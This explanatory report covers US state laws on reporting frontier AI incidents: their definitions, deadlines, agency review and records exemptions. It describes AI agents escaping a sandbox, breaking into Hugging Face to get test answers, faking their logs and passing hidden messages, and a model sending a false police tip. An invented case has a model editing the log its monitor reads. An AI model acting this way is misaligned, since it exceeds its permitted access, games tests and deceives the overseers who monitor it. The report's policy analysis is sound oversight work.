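# What happens to frontier AI incident reports once a state agency receives them

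## What developers must report, and to which agency

Frontier AI incident reporting laws require companies that train the most powerful AI models to notify a government agency when certain dangerous events occur. In the United States, these are state laws, since Congress has passed no comprehensive statute on AI. California acted first, with the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on September 29, 2025. New York followed with the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, and Illinois with the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which passed as SB 315 and became Public Act 104-0538. Companies file these reports in confidence. What a company puts in a report determines how much the agency can learn from it and how much damage it could do if it got out.

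The three laws share most of their definitions nearly word for word. A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, counting any later fine-tuning. A frontier developer is a company that has trained such a model or has started to. It is a "large" frontier developer if it and its affiliates also had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. Every frontier developer must report incidents, but only a large one risks a civil penalty under these laws for failing to report.

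### Four kinds of critical safety incident

The event that a developer must report is a "critical safety incident", a term that all three states define identically, as Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, point out. It covers four kinds of event:

1. Someone gains unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights, modifies them or exfiltrates them, and death or bodily injury results. (Weights are the numbers that training adjusts and that determine the model's output. Anyone with a copy and enough computers can run the model.)
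2. A catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm.
3. Loss of control of a frontier model causes death or bodily injury.
4. A frontier model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. This counts only outside "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior", and only where the manner of it "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk".

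Two of the four incident types use the term "catastrophic risk". It means a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's work on a frontier model, or use of one, will materially contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must also be doing one of three things in that incident: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; acting without meaningful human oversight to carry out a cyberattack, or to do something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it; or evading the control of its developer or user. The definition excludes information that is already public in similar form, lawful activity of the federal government, and harm to which the model did not materially contribute. A fall in a company's share price does not count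 as property damage.

Every kind of incident except deception of the developer is reportable only if somebody has already been harmed. The theft of a frontier model's weights, for example, is not reportable if nobody is hurt. SB 53's whistleblower protections use a wider version of the definition, under which theft of weights also counts if it leads to property damage or loss. But that version only helps to decide which employees are protected, and companies use the narrower one to decide whether to file a report.

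### Contents, deadlines and recipients

A report has four items:

- the date of the incident;
- the reasons it qualifies as a critical safety incident;
- a "short and plain statement" describing it;
- whether it had to do with internal use of a frontier model, meaning the company's own use of the model rather than use by customers.

In Illinois, the reporting form that the state must create has to include all four items, but the clause setting out the developer's own duty omits the question about internal use.

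The four required items do not include the model's name, logs, the cause or a description of the repair. A company could comply by describing the incident accurately in a few sentences. The reasons for filing may be the most sensitive item, because they can put an awkward admission on file with a state government. For an incident of deception, the company must state in writing that its model subverted its controls and that the episode showed a materially increased risk of catastrophe.

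| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Receiving agency | Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) | An office in the Department of Financial Services | Illinois Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security; incident reports also go to the Attorney General |
| Deadline for an incident report | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Start of the clock | Discovery of the incident | A determination that an incident occurred, or facts that support a reasonable belief | Facts that support a reasonable belief |
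| Internal-use summaries | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer sets | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the office agrees to | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the agency agrees to |
| Reporting duties in force from | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027 |

For now, only California's reporting duty is in effect. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version of New York's law on March 27, 2026, according to an alert from the law firm Wiley, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The New York office, called Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT), has already opened registration for large developers, who must register by January 1, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). In Illinois, the duties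 to publish a safety framework and undergo an annual audit start in 2028, but the duty to report incidents starts earlier. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, compares the three laws in more detail.

When the reporting deadline starts to run may matter as much as whether it is 72 hours or 15 days. A company's engineers and lawyers could argue for weeks about whether a model's behavior amounts to deception and whether it raises catastrophic risk. In California, the company can say that it has not "discovered" a critical safety incident until that argument is over. In New York and Illinois, a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred is enough to start the 72 hours, so the notice may be due before the argument ends. Early notices in those states will probably contain little detail, and some will turn out to be wrong.

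All three states also set a shorter deadline for emergencies. If a developer discovers that an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, it must tell a suitable authority within 24 hours, such as a police or public safety agency with jurisdiction. That authority does not have to be the agency that receives other incident reports, so the most urgent information may go first to an office that has never handled an AI incident.

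Under all three laws, a developer that learns more after its first filing "may" send an amended report, so the full account of an incident, with its causes and evidence, is voluntary. New York could change that, because the New York State Senate gave DIGIT the power to make rules and listed "post-critical safety incident information" among the things the office might require.

Members of the public can also report incidents. Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* web page links to a single secure portal for reports from developers and the public, and for the internal-use summaries.

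Because the big developers sell their models nationwide, from January they will often have to report a single incident in all three states, to four recipients counting the Illinois Attorney General. Each law also lets the state designate a federal reporting rule as equivalent to its own, and a developer can then comply by following the federal rule. New York requires a copy of any report filed that way. In California and Illinois, the designated rule need not involve reporting to the state, so the receiving agency might get nothing.

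Large developers also have a routine duty that applies even if nothing goes wrong. They must send the receiving agency a summary of any assessment they make of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally. None of the laws lists what a summary must contain. The duty applies to "any assessment", so a company that assessed nothing would have nothing to summarize. Arnold and Llerena warn that if a reporting duty depends on a risk assessment with no minimum standard, companies have an incentive to skip the assessment or do it loosely. California and New York partly counter this incentive by requiring large developers to publish and follow a framework describing how they assess internal-use risk. Illinois will not have that check until 2028.

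### The Hugging Face break-in and California's threshold

About six months after SB 53 took effect, a case tested its definition of a reportable incident. On July 16, 2026, Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets, disclosed that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. Five days later, OpenAI announced that its own agents, running on GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model, had carried out the intrusion.

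The public broadcaster KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* relays OpenAI's account of the incident. To measure accurately how good its models were at hacking, OpenAI switched off the filters that normally block cyberattacks. It confined the models to a sandbox, an isolated environment whose only link to the outside was an internal service that fetched software libraries. The models found and exploited an unknown flaw in that service, then spread through OpenAI's research network until they reached a computer that could connect to the internet. They had worked out that Hugging Face might hold the answers to the test, and they broke in with the help of stolen credentials. Hugging Face counted more than 17,000 automated actions within a few hours. It stopped the intrusion on its own, days before OpenAI connected the attack to its testing.

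The hack looks like the sort of event that an incident reporting law is for. But at a legislative hearing on August 10, Jonathan Snow, deputy director for homeland security at Cal OES, said that it "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to the San Francisco news outlet Mission Local. An agency spokesperson later told the outlet that SB 53 is not intended to have AI companies report every cybersecurity incident involving them.

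According to Mission Local, neither official explained which parts of the definition were not met. Arnold and Llerena had gone through the definition in July. Incident types that require harm are easy to rule out, because nobody was hurt and the financial damage was limited. That leaves deception of the developer, which they break into three elements.

They were unsure whether the agents' behavior counted as deception. The agents had bypassed OpenAI's restrictions and tried to pass its test with stolen answers. But one could also say that the agents simply used every available means to solve the task, and in July nobody outside OpenAI knew whether they had tried to hide their actions.

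Arnold and Llerena thought the element about evaluations was arguably satisfied. The statute excludes only evaluations designed to elicit deception that subverts the developer's controls. OpenAI had designed its evaluation to elicit hacking inside a sandbox, not an attack on a real company. KQED therefore overstated the exclusion when it reported that the law "expressly excludes" the kind of safety evaluation that OpenAI was running.

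They thought "materially increased catastrophic risk" was the hardest element to satisfy. Most improvements in AI capability make the possible consequences of a model's actions more serious, and a break-in that causes modest losses falls far short of 50 deaths or a billion dollars in damage.

There is also an argument that the incident was reportable. The definition of catastrophic risk lists three dangerous behaviors, and the agents engaged in two of them, an unsupervised cyberattack and evasion of the developer's control. Deception is also the only kind of incident that requires no actual harm, so the small losses at Hugging Face should not decide the question. But the statute doesn't specify how much of an increase in risk is "material", or the starting point from which to measure it. A company or an official who wants to conclude that an increase was not material will rarely find text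 that forbids it.

In late August, after the hearing, METR and Redwood Research, two AI research organizations to which OpenAI had given access, published a report on the agents' behavior. According to Mission Local's summary, the agents had left secret messages for one another and faked parts of their own activity logs. About 1,200 agents found the message board and 700 joined the attack. Faking a log that the developer relies on is hard to describe as anything but deceiving the developer. The case for the deception element therefore looks much stronger than it did in July, and whether the incident had to be reported now depends almost entirely on the question of catastrophic risk.

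Everything the public knows about the case was disclosed voluntarily. METR and Redwood had agreed to look at only 18 days of activity, and not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked. The state would not necessarily have learned more if OpenAI had been required to file with Cal OES, because OpenAI could have submitted a four-item notice without answering any of the questions that Arnold and Llerena say outsiders still had in July. These include how hard the sandbox was to escape, what prompts and incentives the models had, how long detection took, and whether earlier incidents had given warning.

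Similar break-ins by models from Anthropic and Meta also fell outside SB 53, and OpenAI has since asked California to toughen the law, as The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports. The narrow trigger also makes a lack of reports hard to interpret. It could mean that no incident has met the definition, or that a company privately decided that an incident did not meet it. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly committee that held the August hearing, said there, "It's unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53."

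### An invented report in two stages

An invented case makes it easier to follow what happens to a report after it is filed. Suppose that in early 2027 a large frontier developer is using an unreleased model inside the company to write and run code on its research computers. A separate program, the monitor, reads a log of the model's actions and alerts a human to suspicious ones. On Monday, March 1, an engineer notices false entries in the log. The entries hid the fact that the model had given itself access to servers it had no permission to use. Nobody had instructed it to do this, and nobody was testing its honesty at the time.

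By Wednesday the company's safety team believes that the model deceived the monitor and could have used the access it gained to escape the company's control, with catastrophic results. Nobody is in immediate danger, so the 24-hour rule does not apply. The 72-hour deadline in New York and Illinois is Saturday, March 6. If Wednesday also counts as the day of discovery, California's deadline is March 18.

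The company files a four-item notice with each receiving agency and with the Illinois Attorney General. The notice gives a date and states that the model used deceptive techniques to subvert monitoring, in a manner that showed materially increased catastrophic risk. It also describes the event in two general sentences and confirms that it happened during internal use. An outsider who obtained the notice could embarrass the company and perhaps move its share price, but could do little else with it. The agency cannot do much with it either, because it knows that something serious happened but not how, or whether other companies have the same problem.

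In mid-April, after finishing its investigation, the company files an amended report. It attaches transcripts of the model's reasoning and commands, and describes a weakness in the monitoring, which relied on a log that the model could edit. Another developer who read this could check for the same mistake in an afternoon. An attacker could also use it to run an AI agent undetected inside a company that had not yet fixed the weakness. The transcripts might also reveal trade secrets, and a plaintiff's lawyer would be far more interested in them than in the March notice.

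No law required the company to send the April report. Its decision to send it would depend partly on the legal protection the report would have.

### Exemption, evidentiary privilege and use restriction

Three legal rules can protect a report that a government holds. People often lump them together as "confidentiality", but they work against different people.

If a journalist requests the April report from Cal OES under the California Public Records Act, the agency can refuse because the California Legislature exempted incident reports from that act. A subpoena rests on different legal authority, so the exemption does not by itself allow Cal OES to refuse when a party to a lawsuit subpoenas the report.

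An evidentiary privilege lets its holder refuse to hand over information even in a lawsuit. The best-known example covers what clients tell their lawyers to get legal advice. If the law made incident reports privileged, the company or the agency could withhold the April report from the plaintiff as well as the journalist, within the privilege's limits.

A use restriction protects a company by limiting what the government may do with its report. The agency can read the report and learn from it but may not, for example, base a fine on it. This is separate from confidentiality. A public report could still be barred as grounds for a penalty, while a report kept secret from everyone outside government could lead to one if the official who reads it passes it to an attorney general who is free to sue.

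All three states exempt incident reports and internal-use summaries from their open-records laws, but none of the three reporting laws creates an evidentiary privilege or restricts how the state can use these documents. When the invented company's lawyers decide in April whether to attach the transcripts, they can't rely on the reporting laws to stop a plaintiff from demanding them or the state from using them against the company. Older state law may protect a report in court in some circumstances.

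## How agencies review reports and what they publish

In March 2027 the invented company submits its notice to the California Cybersecurity Integration Center through a web form. The Center, which is part of Cal OES, coordinates the state's defenses against cyberattacks and runs the portal for SB 53 filings. How Cal OES must handle a filing depends on who sent it.

Under SB 53, Cal OES "shall review" incident reports from frontier developers but only "may review" reports from the public. The obvious reason is that anyone can use the portal, and many public reports will have nothing to do with catastrophic risk. But some of the people whose reports Cal OES may ignore are well informed. If Hugging Face had reported the July break-in to Cal OES, it would have done so as a member of the public, because the models were not its own, and Cal OES could lawfully have left the report unread.

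*Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 brief from the AI governance think tank GovAI, lists the sources from which the public learned of this year's incidents: independent researchers, AI companies, companies that rogue agents had breached, and government evaluators. Of these, only the AI companies can be sure that Cal OES will read their reports.

The duty to review doesn't cover internal-use summaries either. SB 53 requires Cal OES to set up a channel for them and to restrict which staff can see them, but no provision requires anyone to read them. If six large developers filed every three months, they would send 24 summaries a year. Unread warnings are a known problem in older reporting systems. For example, aviation regulators held years of near-miss data on the airspace around Washington before the midair collision there in January 2025.

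SB 53 does not define "review". An official who opened the March notice, checked that it had the four required items and filed it away would arguably have met the requirement. Cal OES then has no duty on the incident until it writes an annual summary. It doesn't have to investigate, question the company, tell the company what it concluded, or warn other developers who might have the same problem. If an official does ask the company a question, SB 53 doesn't require the company to answer. Cal OES may forward the report to the Governor, the Legislature, the federal government or another state agency. That list doesn't include other developers, though SB 53 doesn't seem to stop Cal OES from issuing a general warning in its own words.

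The older law that created the Center, which the legal database CounselStack reproduces, does require it to alert government agencies and its private partners to cyberattacks. An AI agent breaking into a company is a cyberattack, so this duty could apply to another case like Hugging Face. The duty is hard to apply to the invented incident, because the model attacked nobody outside the company and the warning other developers need is about a design mistake in a monitor.

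The same law requires the Center to write an "AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook", a set of procedures for sharing threat information, by January 1, 2027. Companies that sell AI services to the state will have to share information about vulnerabilities in those services, and the playbook may include voluntary channels for others. The invented company might be able to use such a channel to describe its editable log. But only state employees and contractors whom the state has approved may see threat information shared this way, so Cal OES could not freely pass it on to a rival developer.

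GovAI finds similar gaps beyond California. It concludes that reporting requirements in US states and the European Union do not reliably lead to independent investigations or to safety improvements across the industry. It recommends compulsory independent investigation of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses. It also recommends that developers plan how they will fix a failure, and that someone check afterwards that they did. New York's DIGIT could partly implement these recommendations by itself, using its power to make rules about post-incident information.

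### What a reviewer would need

Cal OES could do far more than the minimum if it had the means. Suppose it gives the March notice to a capable engineer. There is one useful thing the engineer could do that afternoon, which is to pull the company's latest internal-use summary and see whether it described the monitor as reliable. To judge whether the company's account of the incident is right, the engineer would need a good deal more:

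- **Logs.** The model falsified the log that the monitor read, so that log is the worst available record of what happened. The engineer would need a second record that the model could not reach, such as the servers' own list of who connected to them. The company would have to have kept it.
- **Access to the model.** The company may have seen a rare accident or a stable habit, and the way to find out is to run the same version of the model in the same conditions many times. If it falsifies its log in one run out of 1,000, the engineer needs about 3,000 runs for a 95 percent chance of seeing it happen even once.
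- **Skill in evaluating models.** Someone has to work out whether the model was covering its tracks or had picked up a habit of tidying logs for some duller reason, and whether the servers it reached offered a way out of the company's control.
- **Power to ask for more.** All of the above belongs to the company. SB 53 gives Cal OES no right to any of it.

Asking the model to explain itself would give a reviewer of the invented report little reliable information, since the model had already deceived one overseer. Matias and Zhang (2026) argue in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, their response to New York's law, that reinforcement learning (training by reward) gives models an incentive to mislead testers and incident investigators, and that scientists have no reliable way to minimize the problem.

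A careful company might have much of this material ready. In October 2026, three federal agencies published voluntary practices for incidents that occur while developers train and evaluate AI agents. According to *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026), the practices are to preserve evidence, reconstruct what the agents did, keep tamper-resistant logs, analyze root causes, write an after-action report, and strengthen controls before putting the system back into operation. A developer that followed them could answer most of the engineer's questions from its records, but SB 53 would not require it to send those records to the state. GovAI proposes that the law specify which data developers must preserve.

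METR and Redwood specialize in this kind of analysis and had OpenAI's cooperation, but they looked into only part of the Hugging Face case. Although the invented incident is smaller, a skilled reviewer could add little before the April report. That report would make the incident much easier to assess, because an engineer who read that the monitor relied on a log the model could edit would see the problem immediately.

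### Staff, money and expertise

There is little public evidence about who reads the reports. Cal OES's portal page gives no headcount or budget for the job, and neither do the governor's announcements about the agency's AI work.

Cal OES has hired at least one person who has studied how to put SB 53 into practice. Michael Chen co-wrote *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace study on that subject, while at the University of Oxford, and has since moved to Cal OES. The study's author notes do not give Chen's new role, but it probably involves SB 53. Cal OES is competing with AI companies for people with this expertise. According to the same notes, another contributor has since gone to Anthropic, and one of the study's advisers to OpenAI.

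Cal OES's *2025 Leadership Accountability Report* (2025) lists one risk to the agency, the loss of its workforce. Nearly 38 percent of its staff are 50 or older, and about 11 percent are within five years of being eligible to retire. These figures cover the whole agency, which prepares for and responds to every kind of disaster, so they don't show the age or skill of the people who handle AI reports. The report's warning that disaster activations and the extra work caused by vacancies could strain staffing further may matter more. A bad fire season could slow down a review if the reviewers have other emergency duties. The report is dated nine days before companies had to start reporting incidents and doesn't mention artificial intelligence, but this is weak evidence of neglect because a review of internal controls doesn't have to list every new program.

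In August 2026, on the day of the legislative hearing about SB 53, the Governor of California's office announced a new program inside the Center that will use AI to find vulnerabilities, harden networks and respond to incidents (*Governor Newsom announces new AI cyber defense program*, 2026). The governor also told every state agency to designate an AI cybersecurity officer. People with AI cybersecurity skills could help to read a frontier developer's report, but their announced job is to protect state systems and critical infrastructure such as water and power.

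That job is growing as federal support for local governments shrinks. According to the same announcement, federal funding ended in late 2025 for a national center that had monitored threats for thousands of state and local governments at no direct cost to them. The White House has also proposed cutting the federal cybersecurity agency's budget by about $707 million, or 30 percent. Local governments that lose this help will probably turn to the state, which will respond to an attack on a water utility before it reviews a two-sentence notice about an incident that has already happened inside an AI company.

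Cal OES has some background in AI risk. Government Code section 11549.65, as Public.Law reproduces it, directs the agency to analyze, "as appropriate", the threats that generative AI could pose to California's critical infrastructure, including threats that could lead to mass casualties. The results go to the governor. But assessing what someone could do to a power grid with an AI model takes different knowledge from finding out why a model deceived its monitor.

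New York's RAISE Act allows the Department of Financial Services to charge large frontier developers for the cost of running DIGIT, much as the department already charges the banks and insurers it supervises. If DIGIT cost $6 million a year and six developers split the bill evenly, each would pay $1 million, or 0.2 percent of the revenue threshold for a "large" developer. DIGIT should therefore be limited less by money than by expertise. The department has received 72-hour notices of cybersecurity incidents from financial firms since 2017, so it has some practice at handling early, incomplete reports. But Matias and Zhang point out that no standards exist yet for reporting AI incidents or analyzing them afterwards, so DIGIT will have to write its own or borrow someone else's.

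The Illinois agency handles emergency management, homeland security, and nuclear safety. Its staff therefore includes people who oversee a hazardous technology, but monitoring radiation does little to prepare them to read a model's transcripts.

California is building technical expertise in AI, but mostly outside Cal OES. *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), which the Governor signed on September 18, gives the Government Operations Agency until May 1, 2027 to set out how organizations can apply to become independent verifiers of AI models. These verifiers are supposed to be able to examine a model for safety risks, a skill that the reviewer of an incident report lacks, but the order does not connect them to incident reports. Federal bodies that employ people to test models also have no part in California's review unless the state forwards a report to them.

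### Triage, and the prospect of many more reports

Triage means sorting incoming information by urgency. The Carnegie study counts triage among the early design choices that will shape for years how California manages AI risk. It also concludes that California must ensure that the government gets enough information about serious incidents. The study's advisory group included Mark Ghilarducci, a former director of Cal OES.

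An agency can only sort reports by what is in them. The four-item notice has no measure of severity and no model name. Two notices about the same model, or about the same flaw at two companies, could look unrelated. The agency can sort reports neatly only by the answer to the question about internal use, which doesn't indicate urgency. SB 53 also gives Cal OES no power to demand the evidence it would need to check a report. Singer and colleagues describe the law as part of a "trust but verify" approach, in which government bodies have the power to check what the industry tells them, but that description is generous for incident reporting.

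Triage may not have mattered much so far, because Cal OES has probably received very few reports. The reporting threshold is high enough to exclude the Hugging Face attack. Cal OES's portal page gives no count of reports received, and in August the chair of the committee that questioned the agency still found it unclear whether anyone was complying.

More incidents may become reportable. The September order also called for recommendations on adding "a range of loss-of-control incidents" to the definition of a critical safety incident, broad enough to cover those that large developers had recently disclosed. In November, the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) included a proposal to expand incident reporting, which the Government Operations Agency drew up after consulting Cal OES and four outside experts. The announcement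 refers to dozens of recent incidents in which models escaped testing environments and exploited vulnerabilities on other companies' platforms.

Governor-elect Xavier Becerra also wants wider reporting and has promised to put "full incident reporting" into law (Wolffe, 2026, *With Becerra in the wings, Newsom moves to speed up new AI safety rules*). On December 1 Newsom said he would issue an order the following week so that agencies could start their administrative work before the new bills pass. The order could give Cal OES time to hire.

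If a wider definition brought in 40 reports a year and each took one person two weeks to examine properly, reviewing them would take 80 weeks of work, or roughly two full-time jobs. Even five times as many staff would be a small team for a state agency. Finding qualified people is likely to be harder than paying for the posts, because they can usually earn much more at the companies whose reports they would be reading.

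Every year, starting by January 1, 2027, the California Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the law's definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer. This review does not have to cover the definition of a critical safety incident.

### Annual summaries

The public will learn about reported incidents mainly from annual summaries, which are due in California starting January 1, 2027, in New York starting in 2028 and in Illinois starting in 2029. California's statute, as posted on CounselStack, requires the summary to go to the Legislature and the Governor and to give "anonymized and aggregated information" about the incidents Cal OES has reviewed since the previous summary.

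The summary covers only incidents that Cal OES has "reviewed", so it would leave out a report from the public that nobody there opened. It also leaves out internal-use summaries, because they are not incidents. SB 53 does not list any figures that the summary must contain, and even the number of reports seems to be optional.

Cal OES must not publish information that would compromise a developer's trade secrets or cybersecurity, public safety, or national security, or that another law prohibits it from releasing. It must also anonymize what it publishes, which is difficult when only about six companies are likely to file.

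An incident's date could help outsiders identify a company that the summary doesn't name. Suppose the summary covering 2027 contains this line: "In the week of March 1, a developer found that a model in internal use had falsified monitoring records." A company that makes such a discovery might well suspend use of the model, and employees, business partners or reporters might notice. Suppose the company that had the incident has a 50 percent chance of pausing noticeably that week, and each of the other five companies has a 5 percent chance of doing so for ordinary reasons, such as a hardware fault. If outsiders saw exactly one company pause that week, there would be about a 79 percent chance (odds of 19 to 5) that it was the one that had the incident. Without the date, a guess would have had one chance in six.

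If the summary said "2027" instead of "the week of March 1", the clue would do almost nothing to identify the company. Over 52 weeks, each company has about a 93 percent chance of at least one ordinary pause, so four or five of the other five companies would fit the description just as well. The percentages are made up, but the effect doesn't depend much on them. A precise date lets a reader match the summary against everything else known about six closely watched companies.

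Readers can sometimes identify the company behind an anonymous entry without any arithmetic. Hoefer reports that an Anthropic model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July 2026, and that Anthropic detected this in late September. The incident probably falls outside the current definition, but a wider one might include it. If an anonymous entry described a model that sent a false tip to a city police department in July, anyone who had followed the news in October would know the company was Anthropic. Readers could then also link Anthropic to anything in the entry that it had not disclosed, such as why detection took two months.

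Competitors can narrow down which company filed a report further than the public can, because each knows which reports it filed. Readers will also be able to combine summaries from different agencies, since three agencies will summarize many of the same events from 2029. If California gives the month and New York describes the type of failure, the two summaries together could identify a company that neither would identify alone. California's Attorney General must also produce an anonymized annual summary of whistleblower reports, which might describe the same incident from an employee's point of view.

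Statistical offices usually withhold small counts. The federal agency that runs Medicare, for instance, does not release counts between 1 and 10. If Cal OES followed that rule and six companies had one or two incidents each, it could publish at most a yearly total, and only if that total was above 10.

The lesson from an incident is easier to anonymize than the incident itself. The most useful part of the invented April report is its warning that monitors should not rely on a log the model can edit, and that warning makes sense without a date, company or count. Cal OES might still have to omit it, because if another developer has the same weakness and has not fixed it, publishing the warning might compromise that developer's cybersecurity. Cal OES could ask other developers whether they have the weakness before publishing, but SB 53 doesn't require it to ask or them to reply.

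## What open-records exemptions cover and what they leave open

A reporter who wants more than the annual summary can request the records behind it. Suppose that in May 2027 a reporter asks Cal OES for all its records on the invented incident: the March notice, the April report, its emails with the company and its staff's notes. Under the California Public Records Act, the agency has 10 days to decide whether to release them, or 24 in unusual circumstances, and must give its reasons. If the exempt parts of a record are reasonably separable, the agency must redact them and release the rest.

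The agency also has to prove that an exemption applies. The California Supreme Court repeated this rule in *City of Gilroy v. Superior Court* in January 2026. Every government record in the state is open unless the legislature has expressly provided otherwise.

### The three exemptions compared

Cal OES can withhold the March notice and the April report without showing that either contains anything sensitive. The California Legislature exempted from disclosure any report of a critical safety incident submitted to Cal OES under the reporting section of SB 53. That section also provides for amended reports, so the exemption covers the April report too, and the attached transcripts should be exempt as part of it.

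The three laws differ more in what else they mention:

| Record | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident report filed with the receiving agency | Exempt | Exempt | Exempt |
| Internal-use summary | Exempt | Exempt, but with a doubtful cross-reference | Exempt |
| Whistleblower's report | Exempt | No whistleblower provisions | Exempt, but with a wrong cross-reference |
| Unredacted audit report and the auditor's notes | No audit required | No audit required | Exempt |
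| Copy that the agency sends to another government body | Not mentioned separately | Exempt | Not mentioned separately |
| Officials' own notes and emails | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| 24-hour warning to another authority | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |

New York's cross-reference looks like a drafting error. The New York State Senate's *Section 1422* (2026) exempts reports of internal-use assessments made "pursuant to section fourteen hundred twenty-one", but the duty to send them is in section 1422. California's law puts the duty in the earlier section, so New York's drafters may have moved it without updating the reference. A requester could argue that the exemption does not cover the summaries. DIGIT could reasonably reply that section 1421 requires large developers to publish a framework for assessing internal-use risk, so an assessment made under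 that framework is arguably made "pursuant to" section 1421.

The Illinois General Assembly cited the wrong section when it exempted whistleblower reports from disclosure. The exemption covers employee reports made under Section 30, a general clause about duties under other laws, but the whistleblower rules are in Section 20.

### California's written findings

In 2004, California voters approved Proposition 59, which put the right of access to government records into the state constitution. Courts must read a law broadly if it furthers that right and narrowly if it limits the right. When the legislature limits access, it must adopt findings that show what interest the limit protects and why that interest needs protection.

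SB 53 contains a one-sentence finding that making incident reports, internal-use assessments and employee reports public could endanger people or "compromise the response to an incident". The stated reasons do not include protecting trade secrets, which other parts of the law do, or the hope that companies will be more candid in private.

The finding wouldn't help the reporter get the March notice, because the exemption covers the whole report regardless of its contents. It could matter in a dispute over a record that the exemption only arguably covers, such as an email in which an official complains that nobody has time to read the reports. A judge would have to read the exemption narrowly and could look to the finding to see what lawmakers meant to protect. Such an email doesn't threaten public safety, and the reporter could also point out that SB 53 declares an intent "to create more transparency".

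### Records that the exemptions may miss

Even a report may fall outside the exemptions if the incident it describes turns out not to qualify. The exemptions cover reports "of a critical safety incident", and Cal OES concluded that the Hugging Face break-in did not meet the threshold for one. If OpenAI had filed a report anyway, to be safe, a journalist could have argued that it was not exempt. The agency should win that argument. Otherwise, a company that filed early and turned out to be wrong would lose its protection, and the 72-hour deadlines in New York and Illinois make it almost certain that some companies will file reports that turn out to be wrong.

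The agency would have a harder time withholding a report of a near miss that the company admits is below the reporting threshold, such as a theft of model weights in which nobody was hurt. A company that volunteered such a report would have to rely on weaker exemptions than a company reporting a more serious incident.

Officials' emails and notes about incidents are more exposed to disclosure than incident reports, because a staff memo is not a report submitted to the agency. Illinois lawmakers exempted audit "work papers, notes, or derivative documents," but only those the outside auditor prepared. A judge might therefore infer that they deliberately left out officials' notes on incidents.

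Records requests do reach this sort of correspondence. In 2021, someone asked the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) for Waymo's application to deploy its driverless cars. According to Government Technology's *Waymo Sues DMV to Keep Robotaxi Safety Data Secret*, the request covered the form, its attachments and Waymo's answers to follow-up questions.

Suppose a Cal OES engineer emails the invented company in late March to ask whether the model could edit the log that the monitor read. That question contains the main finding of the April report. The company can keep its answer from disclosure by filing it through the portal as an amended report, but the engineer has no similar way to protect the question. Officials who worry about this may telephone instead, or not ask. Guerrero's opinion held that the Public Records Act does not require agencies to preserve records they have withheld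 as exempt. Unless another law requires Cal OES to keep such an email, the agency could delete it on its normal schedule.

Even a refusal to release records can reveal which company filed an incident report. A reporter could send six requests, each for the incident reports of one large developer. If Cal OES answered five by saying that it had no such records and the sixth by citing the exemption, the reporter would know which company had filed, information the anonymized annual summary is meant to hide. Cal OES can avoid this by answering every request the same way, saying that any such report would be exempt, but SB 53 doesn't require it to.

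### Older exemptions that fill some of the gaps

For records that SB 53's exemption doesn't cover, Cal OES can turn to exemptions that apply to all kinds of government records. One of these, California Government Code section 7923.600, covers records of complaints made to certain agencies, their investigations, and their intelligence information. Those agencies include Cal OES, the Attorney General, and the police. If Cal OES investigates an incident, its notes and emails about the investigation should be exempt.

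SB 53 only requires Cal OES to "review" a report, and reading a notice and filing it may not count as an investigation. The less the agency does with a report, the weaker its claim to keep its notes secret. The code that CounselStack reproduces also treats Cal OES as a law enforcement organization when its staff receive criminal intelligence. That strengthens the agency's claim if the notes contain a police tip about hackers, but less so if they are about a design mistake in a monitor.

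The same exemption is the main protection for a 24-hour warning, because SB 53 exempts only what a company submits to Cal OES, and an urgent warning may go to a sheriff or a county health department instead. Police have the stronger basis for withholding it. The press-freedom group First Amendment Coalition's *California Public Records Act* explainer describes a police agency's own reports, notes and findings about alleged crimes as generally exempt, although what a model does on its own may not be a crime. A health department has a weaker basis, since its files qualify only if it compiled them for "correctional, law enforcement, or licensing purposes".

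The exemption isn't automatic, even for police. In the Gilroy case, a legal aid group requested records of homeless encampment sweeps, including police bodycam footage. The trial judge let the city withhold footage of two encounters that ended in citations, but ruled that the city should have watched its footage before claiming a blanket exemption.

A second fallback is the trade-secret privilege in California's Evidence Code, which the Public Records Act incorporates. The owner of a trade secret can refuse to disclose it and can stop others from doing so, unless the privilege would tend to conceal fraud or "otherwise work injustice". Transcripts that show how a company trains or supervises an unreleased model might qualify. The March notice would not, because being embarrassing does not make a fact a trade secret. A requester could also argue that the privilege does not apply when it would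 hide a danger to the public, because that would be an injustice.

As a last resort, an agency can withhold any record under a balancing test if it shows that, on the facts of the particular case, the public interest in secrecy "clearly outweighs" the public interest in disclosure. A health department could probably meet that test during an emergency, but it would have a much weaker case a year later, when the danger was over.

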